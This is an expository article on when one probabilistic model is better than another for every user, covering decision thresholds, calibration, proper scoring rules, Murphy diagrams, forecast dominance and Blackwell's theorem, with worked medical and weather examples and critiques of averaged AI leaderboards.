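# When one AI model can be said to be better for every user

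## What does it mean for a model to be better for a user?

Developers and outside testers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They publish the results on leaderboards, which rank models by score. The score is nearly always an average of some kind. A prominent example is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. It adds that the index may not apply to every use case.

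That caveat matters because users care about some errors far more than others. A user here is anyone who acts on a model's output and bears the consequences of its errors. Most scores count a miss the same whether a hospital overlooks a tumour or a mail provider lets through an advertisement. So a model can have the better average score and still be the worse choice for a particular user, perhaps for a great many. For the simplest kind of model, one that gives a probability for a yes-or-no event, statisticians and weather forecasters have worked out precisely when one model is better than another for every user, regardless of how much each kind of error matters to them.

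### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a model gives the probability that a case is positive, for example that a patient has a disease, a payment is fraudulent, or it will rain. The user then decides whether to act. Acting on a negative case is a false alarm, and failing to act on a positive case is a miss. A false alarm causes the user a loss of F, and a miss causes a loss of M.

If the probability p is right, acting costs the user (1 − p) × F on average, because the case is negative with probability 1 − p. Doing nothing costs p × M on average. Acting is the cheaper option when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

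p > F / (F + M).

The fraction on the right is the user's decision threshold, t. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use the example of an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day costs 0.1 and getting wet without it costs 0.9, so the threshold is 0.1, and it pays to carry the umbrella on any day with at least a 10% chance of rain. (At exactly 10% the two options cost the same.)

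The formula can also be used to work out, from a user's threshold, how much worse the user considers one error than the other. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) point out in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade prostate cancer exceeds 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* works through an example with a 20% threshold, for which the ratio is four.

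Thresholds are often far below one half, so the right action can go against the more likely outcome. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) observes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In its example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment, loses $20 by refusing an honest one, loses the full amount of any fraud it approves, and earns 2% on any honest payment it approves. Because right decisions also have consequences here, F and M must be the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one. On a $1,000 payment, refusing an honest customer leaves the bank $40 worse off than approving, and approving a fraud leaves it $1,020 worse off than refusing, so the threshold is 40/1,060, or just under 4%. On a $50 payment, the threshold is 21/91, or about 23%. Since each payment size has its own threshold, one bank counts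 as many users here.

Thresholds measured in medicine vary widely. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of how probable tuberculosis must be before clinicians treat it. One study inferred the threshold from clinicians' choices about hypothetical patients with HIV. It was 79.6% for a stable hospital inpatient and 3.4% for an unstable one, because delay could kill the unstable patient. People may also not know their own thresholds well. Health workers in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh named 25% when asked directly, but calculations from the harms of the disease and of its treatment gave between 2% and 6%. Clinicians disagree even about routine conditions such as urinary tract infections. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* cites earlier work in which only half of primary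 care clinicians would treat at a probability of 42.3%.

Only the ratio of F to M affects the decision. One can therefore divide both costs by their sum, which turns the cost of a false alarm into t and the cost of a miss into 1 − t. The total that a user with threshold t then pays is the threshold loss:

threshold loss = t × (number of false alarms) + (1 − t) × (number of misses).

Statisticians also call it the elementary score, and *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) uses this form. Some later work doubles both penalties, which changes no comparison between models. Putting every user's losses on the same scale discards the size of the stakes, so a user with pennies at risk looks the same as one with lives at risk. This doesn't affect which of two models a given user should prefer, but it becomes a problem when someone adds up losses across users.

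### Two models and two users

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, 20 are positive. Model A gives probability 1 to ten cases, all positive, and probability 1/9 to the other 90, ten of which are positive. Model B gives probability 0.5 to 40 cases, including all 20 positives, and probability 0 to the other 60.

A is more accurate than B, where accuracy is the share of cases classified correctly with a cut-off of one half. A misses ten positives and gets every other case right, so its accuracy is 90%. B puts 40 cases exactly on the cut-off. Counting them all as positive or all as negative gets 20 wrong either way, so its accuracy is 80%.

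Two users can have different thresholds. A screening clinic has a threshold of 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A surgeon considering a dangerous operation has a threshold of 0.6 if operating needlessly is one and a half times as bad as failing to operate when it is needed.

| User | Model | False alarms | Misses | Threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, t = 0.1 | A | 80 | 0 | 80 × 0.1 = 8 |
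| Clinic, t = 0.1 | B | 20 | 0 | 20 × 0.1 = 2 |
| Surgeon, t = 0.6 | A | 0 | 10 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |
| Surgeon, t = 0.6 | B | 0 | 20 | 20 × 0.4 = 8 |

The clinic does four times as well with B, the less accurate model. A's lowest probability, 1/9, is slightly above the clinic's threshold of 0.1, so a clinic that follows A acts on all 100 cases, just as it would with no model. With B, it can clear 60 people. But B is useless to the surgeon because it never gives a probability above 0.5, so the surgeon never operates, while A identifies ten patients who certainly need the operation.

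This is a rank reversal, in which A is better for one user and B is better for another. "A is the better model" is true when the surgeon says it and false when the clinic does. More testing on the same cases would not settle the matter, because the surgeon and the clinic already agree on all the facts.

The accuracy figures apply to another user, who has a threshold of 0.5 and for whom a false alarm and a miss are equally bad. That user's loss is 5 with A and 10 with B. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, accuracy measures the loss of someone for whom the two errors are equally bad, and argues that few real decisions fit this description. It also uses a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and finds that accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, with a share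 above 50%.

Similar reversals occur with other summary scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, describes a team choosing between two prediction models. The team handles a million cases a month, of which one in a hundred is positive. Each false alarm costs 10 dollars and each miss costs 100 dollars. One model has an AUC (the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.7695, and the other has 0.7471. The model with the higher AUC is the worse choice when the team's capacity to review cases is tightest. However, this team has a quota and must pick the highest-scoring cases until its time runs out, whereas the threshold rule is for users who can decide each case on its own.

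### Taking a probability at face value

Both users in the example took the model's probabilities as stated and compared each one with t. Real users might hesitate to trust a model this way. Whether such trust is wise depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In Gopalan and Hu's example, it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster predicts a 60% chance of rain.

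Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated. A gives 90 patients a probability of 1/9, and 10 of them are positive. B gives 40 patients a probability of 0.5, and 20 of them are positive. Some patients get 1/9 from one model and 0.5 from the other. These predictions don't contradict each other, because the models group the patients differently and each model's probabilities match the share of positive cases in its own groups.

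We therefore cannot use calibration to choose between A and B. A calibrated model can even be uninformative about individual cases. A model C that gives every case a probability of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, since 20 of the 100 cases are positive, but its predictions do not distinguish one case from another. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about any forecast that always repeats the overall average, and *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) has a similar pair of calibrated predictors, only one of which is informative.

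Calibration lets a user trust a model's probabilities. Among the cases to which a calibrated model gives probability v, a share v are positive, so the user calculates the expected losses correctly for that group, and comparing v with the threshold t picks the action with the lower average loss. No other way of using the model's probabilities, including ignoring them, has a lower average loss.

This fails without calibration. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The order of the patients and the AUC stay the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and does not get a biopsy. If model B's predictions are also divided by ten, it gives 0.05 to the 40 suspicious cases, and its accuracy is still 80%. But the clinic, with its threshold of 0.1, now acts on nobody and misses all 20 positives. Its loss rises from 2 to 18, which is worse than treating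 everyone without a model.

A clinic that kept records might notice this, lower its cut-off to 0.01 and bring its loss back to 2. Flores and colleagues note that tuning the cut-off in this way amounts to recalibrating the model. The standard theory of forecast comparison assumes that users make no such adjustment, but take the stated probability at face value and act when it exceeds t. This assumption is about users' behaviour, so it can hold even when the model is badly wrong.

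The assumption that users take a forecast at face value seems fair for a member of the public reading a number off a screen. But an organisation that can check predictions against outcomes and correct them could get more out of a miscalibrated model than the face-value loss suggests. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) treats acting on a forecast as if it were fully correct as one extreme of how people might use it, and warns that the link between calibration and good decisions is fragile in real applications. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) adds that when two models are both miscalibrated, it is far from obvious which is more useful.

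### Proper scoring rules

A tester who has to publish one number for everybody cannot ask each reader for a threshold, so testers usually score the probabilities themselves. At a minimum, the score should be a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when forecasters report what they believe.

Some sensible-looking scores reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. One is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded 1 for rain and 0 for none, where lower is better. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she exaggerates and reports 1, it is only 0.3. If the difference is squared, her expected score is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and still 0.3 for reporting 1, so she does best to report 0.7.

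The squared version is the Brier score. For n forecasts p with outcomes y, each 0 or 1,

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)².

The other common choice is the log loss, the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

log loss = −(1/n) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log loss. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 under the Brier score and 0.22 under the log loss. If it doesn't happen, the same forecast scores 0.64 and 1.61. The two differ most on confident mistakes. A forecast of 0 for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 1, the maximum for a single forecast, and an infinite log loss.

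Threshold loss is also proper, for any t. A forecaster paid according to the clinic's losses has no reason to misreport, because reporting what they believe leads the clinic to the action they expect to lose the least. Many scores are therefore proper, and they can rank models differently, so requiring a score to be proper doesn't determine whose costs should count. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of solar flares from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a better Brier score (0.184) than the one from Trinity College Dublin (0.193). But its log loss was infinite, because it had given zero probability to an outcome that occurred, while Dublin's was 0.587. Similarly, model A is better than model B by the Brier score but worse by the log loss.

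### Better on average, for most users, for every user

Readers of a leaderboard can take "model A ranks above model B" in at least three ways: A is better on average, A is better for most users, or A is better for every user. People easily confuse these readings, but the running example is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose that 55 users are like the surgeon and 45 are like the clinic. A is better for most users. Their losses add up to 55 × 4 + 45 × 8 = 580 with A and 55 × 8 + 45 × 2 = 530 with B, so B is better on average. Neither model is better for everyone. The average also depends on the choice to treat one unit of threshold loss as equally serious for all 100 users. If the surgeons had twice as much at stake as the clinics, A would also be better on average.

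Leaderboards built on votes have a similar problem. LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to their own prompt, fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single quality score and assumes that the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference in scores. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, object that this treats all votes as coming from one average person. In their example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The method puts a first and f last, which matches what most users want but is the opposite of what the rest want. They then construct a second population with identical head-to-head results in which every user's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same leaderboard, so nobody could tell from it whether the top three models include every user's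 favourite or are the three that 40% of users like least.

A model's average rating depends on who votes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 LMArena votes by topic and found that programming made up about 30% of the prompts and that the models ranked differently on different kinds of prompt. The overall ranking therefore reflected, in good part, which models were better for the software developers who happened to visit the site.

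People who consult leaderboards seem to sense that the same costs matter more to some users than to others. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*. Most distrusted the rankings but still used them as rough guides, and seven wanted to see what the models cost to run. The sample is very small and drawn largely from one university, but the wish is reasonable, since the money spent on running a model is one of those costs.

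Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) argue in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* that no ranking of models can satisfy everyone, because practitioners value different things. This is hard to dispute for complete rankings, from first place to last, but some pairs of models could still be ranked the same way for everyone. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky grant that, all else being equal, nobody is worse off with a more accurate model.

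What remains is naturally a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. For example, a train journey that is both faster and cheaper than another ranks above it for any traveller who cares about time and money, but a faster, more expensive journey and a slower, cheaper one stay unranked until someone says how much an hour is worth. Models A, B and C also form a partial order. C gives every case 0.2, so its users treat all cases alike. Because A and B are calibrated, following either of them never leaves a user worse off on average than treating all cases alike. Both therefore rank above C for every user, but neither ranks above the other.

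"Better for every user" is thus a claim that can be true, and it is much stronger than the other two. It also looks hard to check. Two users were enough to refute it for A and B, but establishing it for another pair would require comparing losses at each of the infinitely many thresholds between 0 and 1.

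## How can one curve show the verdict of every user?

A graph can show how the models compare at all of those thresholds at once. The horizontal axis is the decision threshold t, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the threshold loss of a user with that threshold who follows the model. The better model for each user is the one with the lower curve at that user's threshold. Statisticians call the graph a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew closely related graphs for weather forecasts in the 1970s.

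The curves for models A and B come from counting the errors at each threshold. A's lowest probability is 1/9, so a user with a threshold below 1/9 acts on all 100 cases and raises 80 false alarms, each with a loss of t. A user with a threshold of 1/9 or higher acts only on the ten cases with probability 1 and misses the other ten positives, each with a loss of 1 − t. With B, a user with a threshold below 0.5 acts on 40 cases, 20 of which are false alarms. A user with a threshold of 0.5 or higher never acts and misses all 20 positives.

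| Threshold | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | 80t | 20t |
| From 1/9 to 0.5 | 10(1 − t) | 20t |
| Above 0.5 | 10(1 − t) | 20(1 − t) |

A's curve rises steeply to 8.9 at t = 1/9 and then falls in a straight line to zero. B's curve rises in a straight line to 10 at t = 1/2 and then falls symmetrically. They cross where 10(1 − t) = 20t, at t = 1/3. A user with that threshold considers a miss exactly twice as bad as a false alarm. Users who mind misses more than that, such as the clinic, should use B, and users who mind them less, such as the surgeon, should use A.

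A user without a model can act on everybody, for a loss of 80t, or on nobody, for a loss of 20(1 − t). The lower of these two losses at each t is the baseline, and it is also the curve of model C, which gives every case 0.2. The curves of A and B never rise above the baseline. A's curve matches it when t is below 1/9, so A doesn't help those users, and B doesn't help users with t above 0.5 for the same reason. The miscalibrated version of B, which divides every probability by ten, has a loss that jumps from 1 to 19 at t = 0.05, where the baseline is 4.

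Published Murphy diagrams usually show the loss per case, which would put A's peak at 0.089. Dimitriadis and colleagues also double every loss, so the height of the curve at t = 0.5 is the share of cases the model gets wrong.

### From threshold losses to proper scores

So far the diagram covers only users who face a single yes-or-no choice. But it also settles how two models compare under every proper scoring rule, because each of these rules is a weighted average of threshold losses. For a forecast p and an outcome y,

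S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ Sₜ(p, y) dH(t).

Here Sₜ is the threshold loss on a single case, and H is the weighting, which sets how much each threshold counts. The weighting is never negative, but its total doesn't have to be one. If all the weight is on a few thresholds, the integral is a weighted sum, such as three times the clinic's loss plus the surgeon's.

The Brier score is the easiest case to check. It gives every threshold the same weight, 2. If the event happens, the users who lose are those who failed to act, with thresholds from p to 1, and their losses add up to

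∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − t) dt = (1 − p)².

If it doesn't happen, the users who lose are those who acted, with thresholds from 0 to p, and their losses add up to

∫₀ᵖ 2t dt = p².

Each score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The forecast of 0.8 from the previous section scored 0.04 when the event happened, because only users with thresholds between 0.8 and 1 failed to act, and a miss does them little harm. It scored 0.64 when the event did not happen, because everyone with a threshold below 0.8 acted unnecessarily.

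The weighting can also represent one person's uncertainty about the decisions ahead, as Levinstein (2017) treats it in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. The weight on a threshold is the chance of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by what would be at stake. He imagines a bet that pays $2 if an event happens and costs a random amount between $0 and $2. Someone who gives the event probability p buys the bet whenever the price is below 2p. She loses what she paid if she bought the bet and the event doesn't happen, and she misses a profit if she didn't buy it and the event happens. Her average loss in dollars over all possible prices, compared with someone who knew the outcome, equals her Brier score.

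The Brier score might be a lucky case, so it is worth seeing why the same holds for other proper scoring rules. Suppose a forecaster believes p but reports q. Her expected score is

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

For a fixed report q, the expected score is a straight line in p, and each possible report gives a different line. Because the rule is proper, no line is lower at p than the one for the honest report. The expected score of an honest forecaster, G(p), therefore equals the height of the lowest line at each p. A curve formed this way can only bend downward, so its slope never increases as p rises. The weight on a threshold t is the rate at which the slope falls there, so it is never negative.

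To recover the score from these weights, note that the line for the report p touches G at p, so it has the same slope there, G′(p). Its height at the right-hand end, where the event is certain, is S(p, 1). Hence

S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p) × G′(p).

If a perfect forecast scores zero, then G(1) = 0, and integration by parts turns the right-hand side into the integral of (1 − t) × (−G″(t)) from p to 1. This is the sum of 1 − t over all the users who failed to act, with −G″ as the weighting. The left-hand end of the line gives the matching formula for y = 0. For the Brier score, G(p) = p(1 − p), with slope 1 − 2p, which falls at the constant rate of 2. G can also have a corner, where the slope drops suddenly, and the threshold at the corner then gets a lump of weight. (Some rules give a perfect forecast a score other than zero. The difference depends only on the outcome, so it is the same for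 every model.)

### Users with more than two options

Many users have more than two options. A doctor might send a patient home, order a test or start treatment, and no single threshold describes that choice. Suppose the losses are as follows, where p is the probability that the patient is ill.

| Option | Loss if healthy | Loss if ill | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 10 | below 1/8 |
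| Test | 1 | 3 | between 1/8 and 1/2 |
| Treat | 4 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The doctor has two thresholds, 1/8 for testing and 1/2 for treating. Her losses equal the total losses of 14 ordinary users, eight with a threshold of 1/8 and six with a threshold of 1/2. If she treats a healthy patient, all 14 have raised a false alarm, and their losses add up to 8 × 1/8 + 6 × 1/2 = 4. If she sends an ill patient home, all 14 have missed the illness, and their losses add up to 8 × 7/8 + 6 × 1/2 = 10. If she tests an ill patient, only the six with a threshold of 1/2 have missed it, and their losses add up to 6 × 1/2 = 3. The other entries in the table also match.

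We can therefore read the doctor's result off the Murphy diagram without going back to the cases. A's loss is 8.75 at t = 1/8 and 5 at t = 1/2, so her total loss with A is 8 × 8.75 + 6 × 5 = 100. B's loss is 2.5 at t = 1/8 and 10 at t = 1/2, so her total loss with B is 8 × 2.5 + 6 × 10 = 80. She should use B, even though A is better at t = 1/2.

The same decomposition works for any list of options. The expected payoff of each option is a straight line in p. A user who always picks the best option gets the upper edge of these lines, so the best attainable payoff is a convex function of p, meaning that its slope never decreases. Any convex function of one variable is a straight line plus a collection of hinges, where a hinge at t is zero up to t and then rises in a straight line: max(0, p − t). The best payoff of a user with just two options and threshold t is also a straight line plus a hinge:

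−(1 − t)p + max(0, p − t).

So a user with many options can be treated as a weighted sum of users with two options each, plus a straight-line part that comes out the same whichever model the user follows. The weight on each threshold is the change of slope there. For the doctor, the weights are 8 at 1/8 and 6 at 1/2. Someone who chooses from a continuous range, such as a dose or an amount of insurance, has weight spread over a range of thresholds.

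Levinstein handles several options more simply. His character Alice can take an umbrella, wear a raincoat or stay at home, and he reduces this to whether she takes the umbrella. That is enough to predict whether she takes it. But her loss if she leaves it behind still depends on which of the other two options she picks, and the hinges account for that too.

The argument depends on some assumptions about users. Levinstein excludes cases in which the action or the belief itself changes the chance of the event, and people who value holding a belief for its own sake. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, lists two apparent deficiencies of the weather forecasters' version of the model. It requires numerical consequences, and users who care only about their average long-run expense. His remedy is to replace money with utility. A cautious user then has different numbers in her table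 of losses, and so different thresholds, but the hinges work as before. The theory still doesn't cover a team with a fixed quota of cases, like the one in the previous section.

### Forecast dominance

One forecast dominates another if its expected score is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. There are infinitely many such rules, so we can't check them one by one, but each is a weighted average of losses at different thresholds, with nonnegative weights. If the first forecast's curve in the Murphy diagram is nowhere above the second's, its weighted average is no higher either, whatever the weights. If its curve is higher at even one threshold, the first forecast is worse under the loss at that threshold, which is itself a proper score. So one forecast dominates another exactly when its curve is no higher at any threshold, and that dominance also holds for every user with more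 than two options.

The definition allows ties, so A dominates C even though users with thresholds below 1/9 do equally badly with both. It doesn't allow exceptions, however small the range of thresholds or the difference in loss. A single summary of the curves can't replace the comparison at each threshold. The area under A's curve is 4.44 and the area under B's is 5. Doubling these areas and dividing by the 100 cases gives Brier scores of 0.089 for A and 0.1 for B. A has the lower, and so better, score, but B is better for everyone with a threshold below 1/3.

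The word "expected" in the definition refers to the process that generates the cases, and a test set is only a sample from that process. *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (Ehm and Krüger, 2017) distinguishes a forecast that is at least as good on average over a whole series from one that is at least as good at every step, which is a much stronger property. A model could dominate another over the year and still be the worse choice every winter, which would matter to a user who needs it only in winter.

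Most of this theory is decades old, and much of it comes from weather forecasting. In 1955 J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier, who gave the Brier score its name, showed that it is worth protecting something against bad weather when the probability of that weather exceeds C/L, where C is the cost of protection and L is the loss it prevents. This is the threshold formula, because a false alarm wastes C and a miss costs L − C more than protecting would have. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a version of the weighted-average theorem in 1966. Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that each proper scoring rule corresponds to a convex function, which is the curve G turned upside down. In 1977 Murphy described three diagrams for people with different ratios of C to L, which showed respectively a forecast's expense, its saving over always using the long-run frequency, and its value relative to a perfect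 forecast. Mark Schervish used the weighted-average theorem in 1989 as a general method for comparing forecasters.

Dimitriadis and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, had proposed much the same plot in 2011 under the name "Brier curve". In a 2016 journal paper, Ehm and colleagues gave the Murphy diagram its present name and extended the theorem from probabilities to forecasts of a quantity, such as the average or a quantile of tomorrow's wind speed. No equally simple family of basic scores seems possible for probabilities over three or more outcomes. Ehm and colleagues also solved the practical problem that nobody can inspect a curve at infinitely many points.

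### Checking finitely many points

With real data, a user's actions change only when the threshold t passes a probability that the model outputs. The probabilities from both models divide the horizontal axis into intervals. Within each interval, the numbers of false alarms and misses stay the same for both models, so both losses are straight lines in t. Their difference is also a straight line, so if it is not above zero at either end of an interval, it cannot be above zero in between. Below the lowest probability, users of both models act on every case, and above the highest they act on none, so the two losses are equal there.

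It is therefore enough to check the ends of the intervals. A curve can jump at a mark, so each mark needs two checks, one at the stated probability and one just below it (the left-hand limit). Two models and 100 cases give at most 200 marks and 400 checks, which a computer does instantly. For A and B, two checks are enough to rule out dominance, because A has the higher loss at t = 1/9 (8.9 against 2.2) and B has the higher loss at t = 0.5 (10 against 5).

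An example with two cases, one positive and one negative, shows why the left-hand limits matter. Model X gives both cases 0.6 and model Y gives both 0.4. At t = 0.4, X's user acts on both cases and loses 0.4 through one false alarm, while Y's user acts on neither and loses 0.6 through one miss. At t = 0.6, neither user acts, and both lose 0.4. If we compare losses only at these two thresholds, which are the probabilities the models give, X dominates Y. But just below t = 0.6, X's user acts on both cases and loses almost 0.6, while Y's user loses just over 0.4. Y is better for every user with a threshold between 0.5 and 0.6.

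### How often one forecaster dominates another

Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, studied ten people who forecast the same 21 world events for a public forecasting website. They could not release the real forecasts, so they published artificial ones with similar properties. The forecasters' rankings depended heavily on the score used. Forecaster 1 ranked third by the Brier score but last by the log loss, mainly because of confident mistakes. Forecaster 7 ranked sixth by the Brier score but first by a score with most of its weight on high thresholds.

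Ehm and colleagues drew Murphy curves for the ten forecasters in the artificial data. One forecaster dominates the other in only three of the 45 pairs: forecaster 3 dominates 6 and 8, and forecaster 5 dominates 10. The other 42 pairs have no order that holds for every user. This is easy to miss when comparing only a few scores. All three scores in Merkle and Steyvers's rankings favor the same forecaster in 22 pairs, but in 19 of those, the other forecaster is better for some users.

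Forecasters 3 and 10 are the most striking of these pairs. Forecaster 3 has the best Brier score and the lowest curve over a wide range of thresholds, while forecaster 10 has the worst Brier score. But forecaster 3 gave a probability of 1 to an event that did not happen, so even users with very high thresholds acted on it. Forecaster 10 never gave a probability above 0.91. Only three of the 21 events happened, so a user with a threshold of 0.95 who follows forecaster 10 never acts, misses all three and loses 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. With forecaster 3, the same user has one false alarm and two misses and loses 0.95 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.05. Forecaster 10 is joint best for all thresholds from 0.91 upwards, but this is hardly a sign of skill, since it only means that these users do best by never acting.

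Four other forecasters (2, 5, 7 and 9) each have the lowest curve alone over some range of thresholds, but some of these ranges are very narrow. Forecaster 9, for example, has the lowest curve alone only from 0.02 up to 0.04. At lower thresholds, its users raise as many false alarms as forecaster 3's users, and from 0.04 upwards they miss an event that happened after forecaster 9 gave it a 4% chance. With only 21 events, one different outcome could remove a range like this, so two curves crossing in a small sample is weak evidence about future cases.

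The curves also explain why the Brier score and the log loss disagreed about the Korean and Dublin forecasts of solar flares. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, Dublin has the lower curve for thresholds up to about 0.3 and Korea has the lower curve above 0.5, so a score can favour either forecast, depending on which thresholds it weights most. The forecast from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration dominates the Korean one, so nobody who acts on stated probabilities had a reason to prefer the Korean forecast on those days. The American forecast also beats one from the Royal Observatory of Belgium on the Brier score, the log loss and the error rate, but its curve is lower only "nearly throughout", so it does not quite dominate.

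Ehm and colleagues compared two sets of estimates, covering 186 quarters, of the probability that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter. One set came from a survey of professional forecasters and the other from a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The professionals had the lower loss at every threshold. The difference was clearly larger than chance would produce at low thresholds, but not at higher ones.

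## What makes one model better at every threshold?

Only three of the 45 pairs of forecasters in the previous section ranked the same way for every user. Theorists have found several conditions that guarantee such a ranking. The easiest to picture is that one model provides all the information the other does.

Suppose a hospital runs models A and B on the same 100 patients, who fall into three groups. Ten patients get a score of 1 from A and 0.5 from B, and all ten are positive. Thirty get 1/9 from A and 0.5 from B, and ten of these are positive. The other 60 get 1/9 from A and 0 from B, and none is positive. Model D gives each patient the share of positives in their group, which is 1, 1/3 or 0.

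A user of D with a threshold below 1/3 acts on 40 patients, 20 of them negative, and loses 20t, the same as with B. A user with a higher threshold acts on ten patients, misses ten positive ones and loses 10(1 − t), the same as with A. D's curve in the Murphy diagram therefore follows the lower of the other two curves at every threshold, so D dominates both models. The clinic loses 2 with D, as it does with B, and the surgeon loses 4, as with A.

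A user with a single threshold does no better with D than with the better of A and B, but a user with more than two options can. The doctor who chose between sending a patient home, testing and treating had thresholds of 1/8 and 1/2, and lost 100 with A and 80 with B. She loses only 8 × 2.5 + 6 × 5 = 50 with D, because A and B each performed poorly at a different one of her thresholds.

We can also recover A and B from D by merging groups. Merging D's two lower groups gives 90 patients with 10 positives, which is A's group at 1/9. Merging the two upper groups gives 40 patients with 20 positives, which is B's group at 0.5. Anyone who has D can therefore do whatever a user of A or B could do. Merging groups can't turn A into B or B into A.

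### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell turned this idea into a general theorem. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares sources of information about an unknown state of the world, such as blood tests for a disease, and considers two ways to rank them. Under the first, which Blackwell takes from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, source A is more informative than source B if A's users can match any result that B's users can achieve, in every decision problem. The second, which doesn't refer to decisions, ranks A above B if someone who sees only A's signals can imitate B's by adding random noise. The noisy version is now called a garbling.

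QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a numerical example that we can read as a medical test with three results. Ill patients get a high result 60% of the time, a middle one 30% and a low one 10%. For healthy patients, the high and low figures are swapped. If a nurse reports only "high" or "low", and tosses a coin to choose between them when the result is in the middle, the reports are a garbling of the test. Ill patients are then reported as "high" 75% of the time and healthy patients 25%.

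Nobody can recover the original results from the nurse's reports. If half the patients are ill, a high result on the original test means about an 86% chance of illness (6/7), while a "high" report from the nurse means only a 75% chance. More noise can only move that figure closer to 50%.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If the second source is a garbling of the first, a user of the first can add the noise and act as if they had seen the second, so having the first source can't be worse. The converse is more surprising. If the second source is not a garbling of the first, users of the first do worse in at least one decision problem. In 1951 Blackwell proved this for two possible states, which covers yes-or-no events, and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending the result to sources with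 finitely many possible signals, and then removes that restriction. The resulting partial order of sources is called the Blackwell order.

For two states, Blackwell's 1951 paper also has a test that needs no search for the right noise. Let F(x) be the share of cases to which a source gives a probability of x or less. One source ranks above another exactly when the area under its F, from 0 up to t, is at least as large at every t. (Blackwell gives both states equal weight, but as QuantEcon notes, the ranking comes out the same from any starting probability that rules neither state out.)

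For calibrated models this test is the Murphy diagram in another form. If a share π of the cases is positive, the average loss per case of a user with threshold t is

t(1 − π) − ∫₀ᵗ F(x) dx.

The first term is the loss from acting on every case, and the integral is how much the model reduces that loss by clearing some of them. For A at t = 0.5, the first term is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A gives 1/9 to 90% of cases, so the integral is 0.9 × (0.5 − 1/9) = 0.35. A's loss is therefore 0.05 per case, or 5 per hundred, as before. The first term is the same for every model on the same cases, so the model with the larger integral has the lower curve.

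### More spread is better, if the model is calibrated

In 1983 Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg applied this reasoning to weather forecasters, calling one calibrated forecaster more refined than another if the second's forecasts are a garbling of the first's. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2018) extends their result from probabilities to forecasts of the average of any quantity. One calibrated forecast dominates another exactly when it is larger in convex order, meaning that the average of every convex function is at least as high over its values as over the other's.

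A larger forecast in this sense is more spread out. We can get it from the smaller forecast by splitting groups into parts with higher and lower probabilities, while keeping each group's average the same. For example, D splits A's group of 90 patients at 1/9 into 30 at 1/3 and 60 at 0. Krüger and Ziegel point out that the preference is reversed in finance, where a cautious investor prefers the less spread-out of two returns with the same average. Spread is good in a calibrated forecast because the forecaster can only move away from the overall average by finding cases that really differ.

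A larger variance in its forecasts isn't enough to make a model better at every threshold. A's forecasts have a variance of 0.071 and B's have 0.060. For calibrated forecasts of these cases, the Brier score is 0.16 minus the variance, so A has the better Brier score. But most of A's variance comes from moving the forecasts for ten patients up to 1, while much of B's comes from moving the forecasts for 60 patients down to 0, which is what the clinic needs.

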